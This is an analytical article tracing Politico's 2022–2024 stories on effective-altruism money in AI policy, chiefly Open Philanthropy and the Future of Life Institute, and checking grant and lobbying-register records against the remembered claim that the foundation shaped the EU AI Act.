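# Politico Europe's reporting on effective-altruism money and the EU AI Act

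## What Politico reported about Brussels, London and Washington

Between November 2022 and March 2024, the news organisation Politico published separate stories about people with ties to effective altruism who were trying to shape rules on artificial intelligence in Brussels, London and Washington. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good, and part of it gives priority to preventing catastrophes from AI. The donors in the Brussels story were different from those in the Washington story, but readers often remember the coverage as one exposé in which the American foundation Open Philanthropy bought influence over the European Union's rules for the largest AI models.

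The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, negotiators reached a political agreement in December 2023, and the law came into force in August 2024. Much of the late argument concerned foundation models, large AI models trained on broad data that can be adapted to many tasks. According to *Byte by byte* (2023), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which tracks business lobbying in Brussels, the release of ChatGPT pushed these models up the agenda of the trilogues. These were the closed final talks between the European Parliament, the Council of member states and the Commission, held through the second half of 2023. Big technology companies lobbied for little or no regulation of the models. The finished Act uses the term "general-purpose AI models" for roughly the same thing, and it puts extra duties on the most capable ones because of their "systemic risk", meaning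 the risk of large-scale harm.

Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is a grant-making body funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, date its programme on AI risk to 2016 and put its grants to the field at $330 million by 2023, more than any other funder's. The Future of Life Institute is a separate non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology. Max Tegmark, a professor at MIT, co-founded it in 2014. Its main concern is existential risk, meaning human extinction or permanent and drastic damage to humanity's future. Campos and Schiff also record that Elon Musk gave it $10 million in 2015. The Future of Life Institute (2026) now describes itself as the world's oldest and largest AI think tank, with more than 35 full-time staff in the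 United States and Europe. Its Brussels office had three people when Politico first wrote about its work there.

The summaries of Politico's stories that follow come from other publications that quoted or retold them, not from Politico's own pages.

### Brussels, November 2022

Politico's European edition published "Stop the killer robots! Musk-backed lobbyists fight to save Europe from bad AI" on 29 November 2022. The fullest retelling is an unsigned, abridged version in rough English on the Armenian news site NEWS.am.

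Politico reported that the Future of Life Institute had opened its Brussels office in mid-2021, as discussion of the Commission's proposal began. Mark Brakel, a Dutch former diplomat, had joined that May and directed the institute's European policy. The staffing figure fits what Brakel and Uuk wrote at the end of January 2022, when they introduced themselves as the whole EU team and advertised for a third member, a policy analyst. They did so in a question-and-answer thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, which is a small piece of evidence for the ties that Politico described.

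Politico reported considerable influence for an office of that size. According to NEWS.am's retelling, the institute had affected some of the most controversial parts of the AI Act over the previous year, and Google and Microsoft had lost arguments to it. The retelling gives only one example in any detail. The Commission's proposal banned AI that manipulates people's behaviour, but only if it used "subliminal" methods, and Brakel thought this would leave loopholes. Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal who was one of the two members steering the Act through the European Parliament, was by then pushing for a broader ban. He and Brakel wanted similar things, but the retelling doesn't show that either persuaded the other. Establishing what happened to the institute's proposals would require evidence from the law's drafts.

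The backers Politico named were Musk, Jaan Tallinn of Skype, and Vitalik Buterin, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur whose gift to the institute was worth about $665 million. NEWS.am's version does not mention Open Philanthropy. It is an abridgement and may have cut the name, so it is weaker evidence than the original text would be, but the backer Politico named in its headline was Musk.

Politico saw two liabilities in the group. One was Musk, who had just bought Twitter and begun mass layoffs there, and whose troubles with regulators might make lawmakers nervous about talking to an organisation he had funded. The other was effective altruism, which Politico introduced as a controversial ideology popular with technology billionaires. One of the movement's biggest donors had been Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX had gone bankrupt earlier that month.

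Still, the people Politico interviewed spoke fairly well of the institute's work, and most agreed that it had been effective. Kai Zenner, digital policy adviser to Axel Voss, a centre-right member of the European Parliament (MEP) who worked on the Act, called the lobbyists "rather pragmatic" and credited them with legal and technical expertise. He thought they were a bit too worried about technology at times but raised plenty of good points. Others feared that talk of unlikely threats would distract from pressing ones. Brakel replied that failures such as plane crashes caused by an autopilot were already AI safety failures.

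The story appeared one day before OpenAI released ChatGPT and about a year before the last trilogues on the Act. It could therefore cover lobbying over the Commission's draft and Parliament's early amendments, but not the fight over foundation models in late 2023.

### London, September 2023

Laurie Clarke's "How Silicon Valley doomers are shaping Rishi Sunak's AI plans" appeared on 14 September 2023, again in the European edition. It covered British policy, although the United Kingdom had left the EU and had no vote on the AI Act. Clarke examined how Sunak's government turned towards AI safety in the months before Britain hosted an international summit that November, and the part that people close to effective altruism had played in that turn.

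Later writers used the story mainly as evidence about which AI risks received priority. The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the AI industry, cites it for the claim that worries about existential risk often eclipsed the material harms of corporate control of AI. Within the movement, James Herbert, who worked for the national organisation EA Netherlands, complained on the Effective Altruism Forum of an underlying narrative about "a covert group exercising undue influence over the government". Another participant in the thread stopped reading at a sentence where Clarke said effective altruists wanted superintelligent AI at all costs, and called it inaccurate. A third thought most effective altruists would find the idea abhorrent. Their objection to that sentence looks right, since the movement spends hundreds of millions of dollars on the dangers of advanced AI.

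Open Philanthropy's money does turn up in the British debate that autumn, in a document that links to Clarke's story but reports its own findings. The Citizens' *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023), by a British campaign group, went through the members of the Frontier AI Taskforce, the government body preparing the summit. Two of its cases involve the foundation:

- David Krueger, an AI researcher on the taskforce, had received grants of $1 million and $250,000 from Open Philanthropy, along with money from other funders close to effective altruism.
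- Paul Christiano, another member, had been a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy in 2017, when it gave $30 million to OpenAI, where he then worked.

These disclosures concern individual researchers. The Citizens used them to ask why the government had chosen these people over others with a different outlook, but did not show that a grant had changed a policy. None of this concerned the EU.

### Washington, from October 2023

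On 13 October 2023, a month after Clarke's story, Politico published one about Open Philanthropy itself, "How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington". Brendan Bordelon, who covers the technology industry's lobbying in Washington, wrote it. The figures people quote about the foundation come from this story and its sequels.

The Washington reporting centred on a fellowship scheme run by the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit funded by Open Philanthropy. Horizon's fellows worked in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks while outside money covered their salaries. The arrangement was legal. Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, explained that the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets non-profits pay for fellows in Congress and the federal government. Bordelon counted more than a dozen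 fellows working on AI, and put Open Philanthropy's support for the first cohort at nearly $3 million.

The story mattered because fellows worked in offices that were shaping AI policy. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was leading an inquiry into how the government should regulate AI, and each of his three main allies in it (Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young) had a fellow working on AI or a related issue. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had recently unveiled a plan to license AI companies, also had one, who had come straight from OpenAI. Lazzaro lists other placements at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and on the House and Senate committees that deal with science and commerce.

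Lazzaro described the foundation as "covertly wielding influence", which goes further than the evidence. Naked Capitalism's *"Effective Altruism" Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* reproduces a passage in which Bordelon himself cited a public Open Philanthropy web page. On that page, the foundation announced that the fellows would help with "drafting legislation" and with educating members of Congress. The announcement does not establish whether the public or their colleagues understood who was paying the fellows.

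The second strand of the reporting concerned think tanks, mainly RAND, a large research organisation that advises the American government. Naked Capitalism, a finance and politics blog hostile to the whole network, quotes the figures. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023 for research on "potential risks from advanced AI" and another $10 million in May for work on biosecurity, which overlaps with fears about AI-designed bioweapons. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, could spend both grants at his discretion. Matheny had earlier overseen technology and national security policy in the Biden White House, and in September 2023 he joined the trust that helps to govern the AI company Anthropic. Bordelon also reported gifts to researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and at the Center for a New American Security. The money for all these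 organisations and other think tanks came to tens of millions of dollars.

Bordelon's most specific evidence of policy work was an email that Jeff Alstott, a scientist at RAND, sent on 19 April 2023 to members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations set up by eBay's founder. It contained a detailed proposal for licensing advanced AI. Alstott wrote that about 40 congressional staffers from both parties had already seen the proposal and that it was not a RAND report, and he asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. Bordelon presented the email alongside the first grant, which was made the same month. The timing is suggestive, and the email shows someone at a grantee lobbying for a rule that many effective altruists favoured, but this does not establish that the grant paid for the proposal.

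Bordelon also connected this to the AI companies. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. In 2016, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman had led a $50 million investment in Asana, Moskovitz's software company. Critics in the story therefore suspected that licences would protect the leading AI firms from competition.

The series continued through December. A 3 December story covered congressional staff funded by companies such as Google and Microsoft, so Bordelon was not writing only about effective altruism. A mid-December story covered RAND's part in drafting President Biden's executive order on AI. On 26 December Bordelon reported that members of Congress had warned a federal science agency about an AI grant to a think tank with ties to the industry, and on 30 December he described the culture clash between Silicon Valley's AI advocates and official Washington.

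The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* relays Politico's reporting on RAND and the executive order but mentions $25 million from Open Philanthropy, while the two grants in the October story add up to $15.5 million. Later grants or a different way of counting might explain the gap. The $15.5 million figure is more detailed, since each of the two grants is listed with a month and a purpose.

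In March 2024, Politico published a long feature on the global contest over AI rules that combined its European and American reporting. Mark Scott wrote it with Vincent Manancourt and other colleagues on both continents.

### The exposé that nobody can find

No known Politico Europe story from 2023 or 2024 ties Open Philanthropy's grants to the positions Brussels groups took on foundation models. The traceable Brussels story is from 2022 and concerns other donors. Clarke's story is about Britain, and the grant figures come from the Washington coverage.

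Politico may still have published a story that has not been found, since a short item in one of its subscriber newsletters would leave few traces elsewhere. When Clarke's story came out, Herbert wrote on the forum that Politico had previously published "similar articles about EA and Brussels", in the plural, and only one is accounted for. He may have been speaking loosely, or he may have meant a second story that is now hard to find. However, Matsakis (2023) wrote in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, published by Semafor on 20 October 2023, that Politico had recently tracked the influence of groups linked to effective altruism in the United States and the United Kingdom. She did not mention Brussels. As a reporter on that beat, she probably would have if Politico had just run a major investigation of the foundation's money there. Politico could still have published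 one later, when the trilogues ended.

Readers could easily have conflated the separate stories, which share a publisher, a movement and a cast of technology billionaires. The Washington series began just as negotiators in Brussels were arguing about foundation models, so somebody following AI policy that autumn would have read about both in the same weeks. Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute are also easy to confuse. In the same short list, two items below the one about Politico, Matsakis described the institute as "funded in part by Open Philanthropy", without giving an amount. A reader who combined the two items would link Politico, Open Philanthropy and the best-known lobbying group on AI risk in Brussels. The traceable Politico stories don't establish whether the foundation's money mattered to that group, which would have to be checked in grant records.

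Herbert recalled an event in Brussels where the host asked him to hide the fact that he worked for EA Netherlands, for fear that opponents would use the link to discredit them. In a setting like that, people might well remember a story about one lobbying group as a story about effective altruism in general, and could then easily connect it with the movement's largest funder.

By November 2025 David Sacks, the venture capitalist advising the Trump White House on AI, was claiming that Open Philanthropy's money had paid for a global public relations campaign about "Godlike" AI, Fortune (2025) reported. He cited polls in which 83% of Chinese respondents, but only 39% of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. A gap between two countries' opinions is little evidence of who caused it, and the alleged campaign would be much larger than a dozen salaries in Washington.

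The article closest in subject to the remembered exposé came from another publisher, the regulatory news service MLex, more than two years after the negotiations ended. In *Is effective altruism's catastrophist risk agenda shaping EU AI enforcement?*, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote that many officials in the safety unit of the Commission's AI Office, which oversees the rules for general-purpose models, had links to effective altruism. The article connects Brussels, the movement and the AI Act, but it is about how officials would enforce a law that the EU had already passed.

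## The critics' case and the replies of the groups and funders

Critics of effective-altruism money in AI policy argue that it draws attention away from the harms AI already causes, that it promotes rules that suit certain AI companies, and that outsiders can't easily see its influence. Evidence on one of these complaints often has no bearing on the other two, so each needs its own answer. Most of the public replies concern Washington, but the Future of Life Institute made its case in an interview about Brussels.

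### Distant catastrophes and present harms

AI Now Institute argues that worries about existential risk dominated the debate in 2023 and drew officials away from making new rules for AI companies and enforcing existing laws against them. It quotes Kamala Harris, then the American vice president, who gave a speech on the sidelines of Sunak's summit that November. Harris called the existential threats profound, but turned to threats, such as faulty and discriminatory AI systems, that were already causing harm and that "to many people, also feel existential". Her speech supports the critics, since a senior politician evidently thought the summit's agenda was lopsided, but it also supports the other side, since present harms had a powerful advocate when they were supposedly being overlooked.

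Loi, Müller and Spielkamp made the complaint in more detail in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (2025), written for AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit that investigates automated decisions. They take long-term risks seriously but object to the "outsized" attention and money that go to artificial general intelligence (hypothetical systems with general cognitive abilities) and to longtermism (the idea that effects on the far future should dominate decisions made now).

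Loi and colleagues object to expected-value reasoning, which multiplies the size of an outcome by its probability. One per cent of a trillion future lives is ten billion, more than the number of people alive today, so on this reasoning even a small chance of preventing extinction outweighs anything a government could do about discrimination this year. They answer that the one per cent comes from asking researchers for their opinions about something that has never happened, not from a measured frequency. They also suspect that the method favours dangers with a simple chain of causes. Human rights violations might erode democracy, and a weakened democracy might then fail to cooperate against an existential threat, but few longtermists study that possibility. They concede that this suspicion would need empirical research.

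Their argument works best against people who give future generations overwhelming weight, but people can worry about an AI catastrophe without doing that. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes a prominent newsletter on effective altruism, told Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, that even AI developers put the chance of human extinction at a few per cent. At three per cent, the expected death toll is roughly 250 million people alive today, without counting future generations. The probability is still an opinion, so that part of the objection stands.

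Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute made a different argument in his 2022 interview with Politico. According to NEWS.am, he counted not only the autopilot crashes but also the storming of the US Capitol as AI safety failures, the latter because a company had trained an algorithm to maximise engagement. He added that the harms might get worse as systems became more powerful. On this view, present and future harms both happen because people build systems they can't properly control, so a rule against one helps with the other.

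Brakel's argument shows that the two concerns can overlap, but his examples are selective. It is much harder to establish what part an algorithm played in the Capitol riot than what part flight software played in a crash. A hiring system that rejects women may be working just as its owner intended, and better control over powerful AI would do little for the applicants. In the forum thread that Herbert started about Politico's London story, a participant who had talked to both camps said that a few of the most committed safety people would always see work on bias as a trivial waste of time. A shared cause won't help much where people with that attitude hand out the money.

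There is little evidence that the money crowded anything out. Loi and colleagues do not name a European rule on discrimination that lawmakers dropped, or a budget that shrank, because of concern about existential risk. Their closest evidence is about how two American companies spend their own money. They read job adverts at OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2025 and thought the adverts favoured speculative scenarios over research on effects on society.

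### Rules that suit AI companies

Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI a $30 million grant. Politico also reported several significant connections between Open Philanthropy and Anthropic, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative American news service. One participant on the Effective Altruism Forum, who was otherwise inclined to trust Open Philanthropy, thought it was perfectly reasonable to raise its links to the companies through investments and board seats.

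Loi and colleagues think that a focus on extinction is convenient for AI companies, whoever pays for it. If AI stays under control, profits are safe, and if it doesn't, nobody will care about profits. A company can therefore look responsible at little cost by funding safety research. This argument is plausible for research but weaker for a law, because testing and documentation cost money long before any catastrophe.

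AI Now's main example is SB 1047, a bill passed by California's legislature in 2024 that would have imposed documentation and review requirements on the largest AI companies for a narrow class of advanced models. Large parts of the technology industry fought it. Anthropic first opposed the bill, then wrote that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but that it was not certain. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. AI Now concludes that companies had welcomed safety only while it was voluntary, and that the interest of philanthropists and governments in existential risk had ended up tying officials more closely to industry. But the fight is also evidence against the idea that binding rules on catastrophic risk benefit the leading companies, because most of them seem not to have wanted this bill.

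In the Brussels case, the obvious reply is in Politico's own 2022 story, which reported that Google and Microsoft had lost arguments to the Future of Life Institute. This is a good answer to the claim that the institute was lobbying for Big Tech, but it doesn't settle much about whether the lobbying helped newer companies. A rule that hurts Google might still help a smaller rival. OpenAI had not yet released ChatGPT when the story ran, and Musk, the institute's best-known donor, founded his own AI company in 2023.

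The AI companies' interests have since visibly split. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called in July 2026 for "mandatory safety testing" and for tighter controls on the chips and techniques that help China build open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. A day later Meta's Mark Zuckerberg argued for spreading AI widely to keep a few companies and governments from controlling it. Even the companies that want regulation disagree about how much. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), OpenAI endorsed a weaker version of a Massachusetts safety bill that month than Anthropic had backed a few weeks earlier. A rule can therefore be bad for Meta, tolerable for OpenAI and welcome to Anthropic. Anthropic's support doesn't show whether it is motivated by conviction or commercial advantage, and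 it may well be both.

Whether AI rules favour the leading companies depends largely on how lawmakers write them. When Politico raised the issue in October 2023, Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, replied that rules for the most advanced models would burden companies with "vast resources, like OpenAI and Anthropic", and so give start-ups and independent researchers an advantage. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser in the Biden White House, told Politico that limits on who may work on risky AI would instead favour today's leaders. Both can be right, because duties that apply only above a high threshold of capability fall mostly on the leaders, while a licence required of every newcomer protects them from competition. The AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk look more like the threshold Levine described, although a start-up that wanted to catch up would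 eventually have to cross it.

### Many grantees and a few donors

A lawmaker who hears the same warning from a think tank, a university centre and a member of staff may assume that they reached it independently. Their agreement is weaker evidence if one foundation pays all three. Lazzaro was worried about this when she described the Washington fellowships as an attempt to sway officials "quietly from the inside".

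Loi and colleagues ask European readers to imagine a foundation placing an adviser with an MEP. The Parliament's president then picks that MEP to chair the committee writing EU-wide AI rules, all with less transparency than EU lobbying rules typically require. They offer this as an analogy to a fellow in Senator Heinrich's office and do not allege that it happened in Brussels. They cite Politico's Washington story of 30 December 2023 for the spread of effective-altruist people and money into politics. A European organisation making this argument would have had strong reason to cite a Politico investigation of Brussels grants if it had known of one.

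Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture who has mapped hundreds of groups concerned with existential risk from AI, makes the broadest version of the complaint. As Roytburg reports, she traces much of the groups' money to a small circle of donors who have together given more than $1 billion, and concludes that the movement is "top down" rather than grassroots. Adelstein replied that the reality is "more fragmented and less sinister". The map doesn't settle the disagreement, because it includes university laboratories and blogs that share language but do not necessarily coordinate. A common donor is a reason to ask whether groups coordinate, but evidence that they do would have to come from messages, meetings or grant conditions.

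Defenders also complain of a double standard. In 2024 Politico published a story on lobbying against strict AI rules by IBM, Meta, Nvidia and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. A participant on the Effective Altruism Forum noticed that its author had earlier written about effective altruists, and objected that he treated industry lobbying as normal but philanthropy as "weird and possibly nefarious". The objection has some merit, since companies have an obvious financial stake and far more money. By Lazzaro's figures, five of the largest technology companies spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022. But the 2024 story called the companies' campaign an "influence web", which is about as critical as the "influence network" of the October 2023 story. Even if the coverage was unfair to philanthropists, that would not make their funding easier for lawmakers to see.

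Some people inside the movement accept part of the criticism. Herbert thought effective altruists relied too much on the "inside game" of influencing officials directly, and that there was a good chance it was wrong to guide society without broader participation. Another participant answered that opponents would always find a label, calling a lone individual a would-be tyrant, a small group a conspiracy and a large group an uninformed mob. That prediction is probably right, but it doesn't address Herbert's worry, which was about legitimacy as well as reputation. A third warned that it was dangerous for the movement to depend so heavily on one foundation, and expected Open Philanthropy to become more controversial fairly soon.

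### Open Philanthropy's answers, 2023 to 2026

Levine also told Politico in October 2023 that Horizon, which ran the Washington fellowships, was separate from Open Philanthropy. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation, he said that Open Philanthropy had taken no active part in choosing the fellows, training them or finding them posts. He also said that Horizon's people had started the fellowship as consultants to Open Philanthropy, until they could set up their own legal entity and pay the fellows themselves. The two organisations may well have worked at arm's length, but the early consultancy fits with AlgorithmWatch's paper, which describes the fellowship that placed someone with Heinrich in 2022 as Open Philanthropy's own.

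The fullest account came on 14 November 2024 from Luke Muehlhauser, whose team at Open Philanthropy handled AI governance and policy. He wrote it for the effective altruists and rationalists who, he thought, misunderstood what the foundation funded, and not as an answer to Politico. In the post, published as lukeprog (2024), in *lukeprog's Quick takes*, he made several points that bear on the critics' case:

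- Open Philanthropy's AI staff spent almost no time advocating specific policies. They funded people and organisations who often disagreed with one another and sometimes advocated nearly opposite policies.
- Most of the AI money had gone to developing talent and producing basic knowledge.
- Grantees regularly proposed policies that almost all the leading AI companies seemed to oppose, along with some that the companies tended to support.
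- AI was a minority of the foundation's work, and it had given far more to global health and development.

If the third point is right, it answers the complaint about company interests better than the 2022 story does, because it covers OpenAI and Anthropic as well as Google and Microsoft. Muehlhauser's post would have been more persuasive if he had named the policies. He also acknowledged that some organisations might prefer funders without Open Philanthropy's past or present connections to AI companies, so he evidently understood why outsiders cared about those connections.

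Muehlhauser also said that Open Philanthropy advised more than 20 other philanthropists besides Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, and had helped move tens of millions of dollars from other donors in the past year. Another participant in the discussion then put Good Ventures' share of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced at 95% or more, which Muehlhauser denied. Either way, Open Philanthropy could steer other donors' money, so a list of its own grants might not capture all of its influence.

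A year later, the foundation responded after David Sacks of the White House accused it of paying for propaganda. A spokesperson told Roytburg, whose article appeared in Fortune on 10 November 2025, that AI had "enormous potential" but also posed unprecedented risks, "a view shared by leaders across the political spectrum". The foundation, the spokesperson said, supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" to manage those risks. This defends the foundation's opinions but does not settle how much its money had changed other people's.

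By September 2026 the foundation had become Coefficient Giving, and its chief executive, Alexander Berger, was speaking more freely. In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, an interview for Semafor, he told Smith (2026) that the effective altruist label "definitely has a lot of baggage at this point". He still believed in using reason and evidence to help others, and said that many of his staff came from outside the movement. Anthropic's executives favour Coefficient and expect to have a great deal of money to give away once the company goes public, so Smith asked about the impression that it was the "Anthropic Foundation". "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," Berger said. That wealth will make the question of interests more pressing, but it can't explain what anyone lobbied for in Brussels in 2023.

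Berger also argued that philanthropy should back causes that have a strong ethical case but might not win a majority vote. This is easy to accept for vaccines or animal welfare, but harder for a law that binds everyone, where Herbert's worry about participation fully applies. Berger saw a public benefit in philanthropy supporting the kind of experts regulators could later hire. Bertuzzi, in an article about the AI Office published that March, treated much the same pattern as a reason for scrutiny.

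None of these four statements mentions Brussels or the AI Act. Muehlhauser comes closest when he says that local funders are more appropriate for some kinds of policy organisation outside the United States. This suggests some caution about paying for lobbying abroad but doesn't rule it out. In another forum post, he listed the draft Code of Practice as an example of progress. The code spells out how companies can meet the Act's duties for general-purpose models.

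One Open Philanthropy employee discussed Brussels directly in an online comment marked as a personal opinion. The employee was "excited about the EU efforts" of the Future of Life Institute and The Future Society, another non-profit working on AI policy, and thought the institute's public campaigning had made The Future Society's conversations with policymakers more productive. The comment doesn't establish that the foundation paid for any of this work, since the employee also wrote that they personally liked more efforts than they thought Open Philanthropy should fund. The employee added that an increasingly adversarial environment limited how transparent the foundation could be without undermining its partners' work.

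### Keeping quiet in Brussels

The partners had their own reasons for discretion. The host of a Brussels event had asked Herbert to hide who employed him. Herbert wrote that many of the effective altruists he knew in policy felt they ought to keep their involvement secret, which he called "a very bad state of affairs". If he was right, people were hiding their links because they feared being accused of hidden influence, and an official who later discovered a link would have more reason to believe the accusation.

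Another forum participant had heard that it was "quite harmful" to call oneself an effective altruist in EU policy "after the politico article". The participant called this "gossip" and did not identify the article or anyone whose career had suffered. The comment is weak evidence of harm, but better evidence that people in the movement believed Politico's coverage had hurt them.

The stigma may also have been milder than people feared. A former civil servant who had kept quiet about effective altruism for most of a career in policy said on the forum that they had decided to be more open about it. The writer said most people they met had either never heard of the movement or viewed it neutrally or positively once it was explained. The writer did not say which country they meant.

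## Who paid the groups that lobbied on the AI Act

Open Philanthropy made its last known grant to the Future of Life Institute in 2020, before the Commission proposed the AI Act and before the institute had a Brussels office. While the institute was lobbying on the law, its money came mainly from a large cryptocurrency donation by Vitalik Buterin. Most of Open Philanthropy's traceable money for EU AI policy came later and went to a fellowship that trains people for careers in the field.

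### The Future of Life Institute before and after Buterin

The Future of Life Institute's *Finances* describes Musk's early money as seed funding for the world's first academic grant programme in AI safety. Jaan Tallinn, who has sat on the institute's board since its founding, has also given money. The institute was still small in 2020, when it took in $482,479 and spent slightly less, according to the tax figures in InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)*.

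Then in 2021 Buterin gave the institute cryptocurrency valued at $665.8 million. Its revenue for the year was lower, at $549.5 million, perhaps because the price of the coins had changed by the time it valued or sold them. Its spending rose that year from about $470,000 to $16.1 million, and it opened the Brussels office. Politico's 2022 headline about "Musk-backed lobbyists" was therefore accurate about the institute's past, but its main donor was Buterin. Bordelon wrote about Buterin's gift in a March 2024 Politico story, "The little-known AI group that got $660 million".

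In 2023, the decisive year for foundation models, the institute declared an income of $624,714, of which $600,000 came from one individual. InfluenceWatch takes these figures from the institute's entry in the Transparency Register, the EU's public database where lobbying organisations declare their staff, spending and funding. Buterin's gift, most of which had become an endowment, covered the rest of the institute's costs.

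The institute's funding in later years is harder to trace. Future of Life Institute's *Financial Statements* for 2025 show that one donor supplied 99% of its revenue, and that $45.2 million came from the Lightcone Foundation. The German parliament's lobby register, in Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), also names Lightcone as the one large donor. But the institute had set up Lightcone itself with a grant of $162.6 million, according to Kindora's *Future of Life Institute*, a profile of its grantmaking, and the institute's executive director sits on Lightcone's board. Most of the 2025 donation was therefore probably Buterin's money returning to the institute, which the German register entry does not show.

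### What Open Philanthropy gave, and when

Open Philanthropy's own database entry, *Future of Life Institute*, lists six grants to the institute, totalling $1,912,000. The largest, described in GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant*, accompanied the research programme that Musk had funded. The table lists these six alongside the foundation's known grants to groups working on AI policy in Europe.

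| Recipient | Date | Sum | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | August 2015 | $1,186,000 | Reducing risks from AI |
| Future of Life Institute | March 2016 | $100,000 | General support |
| Future of Life Institute | May 2017 | $100,000 | General support, mainly to run a call for technical research |
| Future of Life Institute | June 2018 | $250,000 | General support |
| Future of Life Institute | October 2019 | $100,000 | General support |
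| Future of Life Institute | 2020 | $176,000 | General support, for educational materials on AI risk |
| Talos Network | July 2024 | $662,378 | General support |
| Talos Network | After July 2024 | $1,493,840 (two grants) | General support |
| Training for Good | January 2025 | $461,069 (two grants) | EU Tech Policy Fellowship and operating costs |
| Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales | Not known | $110,000 | AI policy research and science diplomacy in the EU and Latin America |
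| Simon Institute for Longterm Governance | Not known | $1,461,194 over two years | General support |

None of the stated purposes of the six grants to the institute mentions Europe or regulation, though a recipient can spend general support largely as it chooses. The grants equalled about 14% of the institute's revenue from 2015 to 2020, and the last one equalled more than a third of its 2020 revenue. The institute ended 2020 with $2.4 million in assets, so it may still have had a little of the foundation's money when Brakel joined in May 2021, but the amount would have been negligible compared with Buterin's gift. Matsakis's remark in October 2023 about the foundation's support was right about the institute's history, but by then the last known grant was three years old.

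The Simon Institute's grant is weak evidence about lobbying in Brussels because the institute, according to Good Ventures, is based in Geneva and works on international cooperation over advanced AI. The Observatorio grant explicitly covers the EU, according to Open Philanthropy's *Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales AI Policy Work*, but it is small and also covers Latin America.

### The Brussels fellowship

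Talos is the new name of Training for Good, so the foundation has given the organisation about $2.6 million in all. Talos's fellowship is the closest European counterpart to the Washington scheme that Bordelon investigated. According to *Talos Network needs your help in 2025*, an appeal to donors on the Effective Altruism Forum, 40 to 50 fellows a year take an eight-week course on EU AI policy and spend a week in Brussels meeting people who work on it. Talos told donors that $18,000 would pay for one more placement at a major EU think tank, and that many placements turned into full-time jobs in AI governance.

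*Announcing the EU Tech Policy Fellowship*, posted on the same forum, openly described the programme as being for effective altruists with "the ambition to play an important role in shaping European AI/Tech policy". A critic could reasonably call that an attempt to gain influence, but it is a slow one, because recent graduates have to finish the course and find jobs first.

The first dated grant to Talos came seven months after the political agreement on the Act. Judging by these dates, the foundation's money came too late to affect the negotiations over foundation models, though it could have helped people who later worked on the Code of Practice or on enforcement.

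Good Ventures' *Training for Good* gives January 2025 as the award date for the two grants to the fellowship. This date is doubtful because the foundation was already calling the organisation Talos in a grant it made in July 2024. It may have decided on the two grants earlier, and the date may record a later payment or a database entry. If it decided before December 2023, these would be its only known grants for EU AI policy during the negotiations, though they were for training two groups of fellows.

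### The Future Society's funders

The Future Society lobbied on the Act itself. LobbyFacts' *The Future Society* (2024), which republishes Transparency Register data, lists three video meetings about the AI Act with members of commissioners' cabinets in October and November 2023, as the trilogues were ending. No Open Philanthropy grant to the group has come to light.

The Future Society declared a budget of €1.99 million for 2023 and named five contributors, who together account for 96% of it:

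- DALHAP Investments Limited, €750,000
- Silicon Valley Community Foundation, €377,000
- Future of Life Institute, €365,000
- Laidir Foundation, €274,000
- Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, €155,000

This is good evidence that Open Philanthropy was not a major direct funder that year. But the Silicon Valley Community Foundation manages charitable accounts for many wealthy donors, and the entry does not show whose money the foundation passed on.

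The Future of Life Institute was therefore funding nearly a fifth of another group's budget while lobbying on the same law. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants mainly on Tallinn's behalf, also lists the grant, but as 365,000 dollars rather than euros. Somebody probably copied the figure without converting it.

Tallinn also gave money directly. The fund's list shows that he gave The Future Society $84,000 in 2022 and $11,000 in 2023, and gave SaferAI, a French non-profit working on AI risk, $214,000 in 2022. New recipients in 2024 included Talos ($123,000), the think tank Pour Demain ($70,000) and the French Center for AI Safety ($48,000). His giving extended beyond groups worried about extinction, with $178,000 in 2023 to AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates the algorithms of online platforms.

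The fund's 2026 round lists Moskovitz as a co-funder of The Future Society, apparently for $277,000. This is the first visible link between his money and the group, and it came more than two years after the political agreement on the Act. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute also published a $129,000 grant of its own, *Talos Network* (2026). The claim that Moskovitz's money supports the Brussels groups is therefore much closer to the truth in 2026 than it was in 2023.

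### Against the technology companies

According to secondary reports of its entry in the EU lobbying register, the Future of Life Institute spent €446,619 on EU lobbying and had the equivalent of 3.25 full-time staff working on it. The sum is best treated as a rough guide, because neither the figures nor the year they cover is confirmed, and LobbyFacts notes that since September 2021 the register has not required non-commercial organisations to give a lobbying budget.

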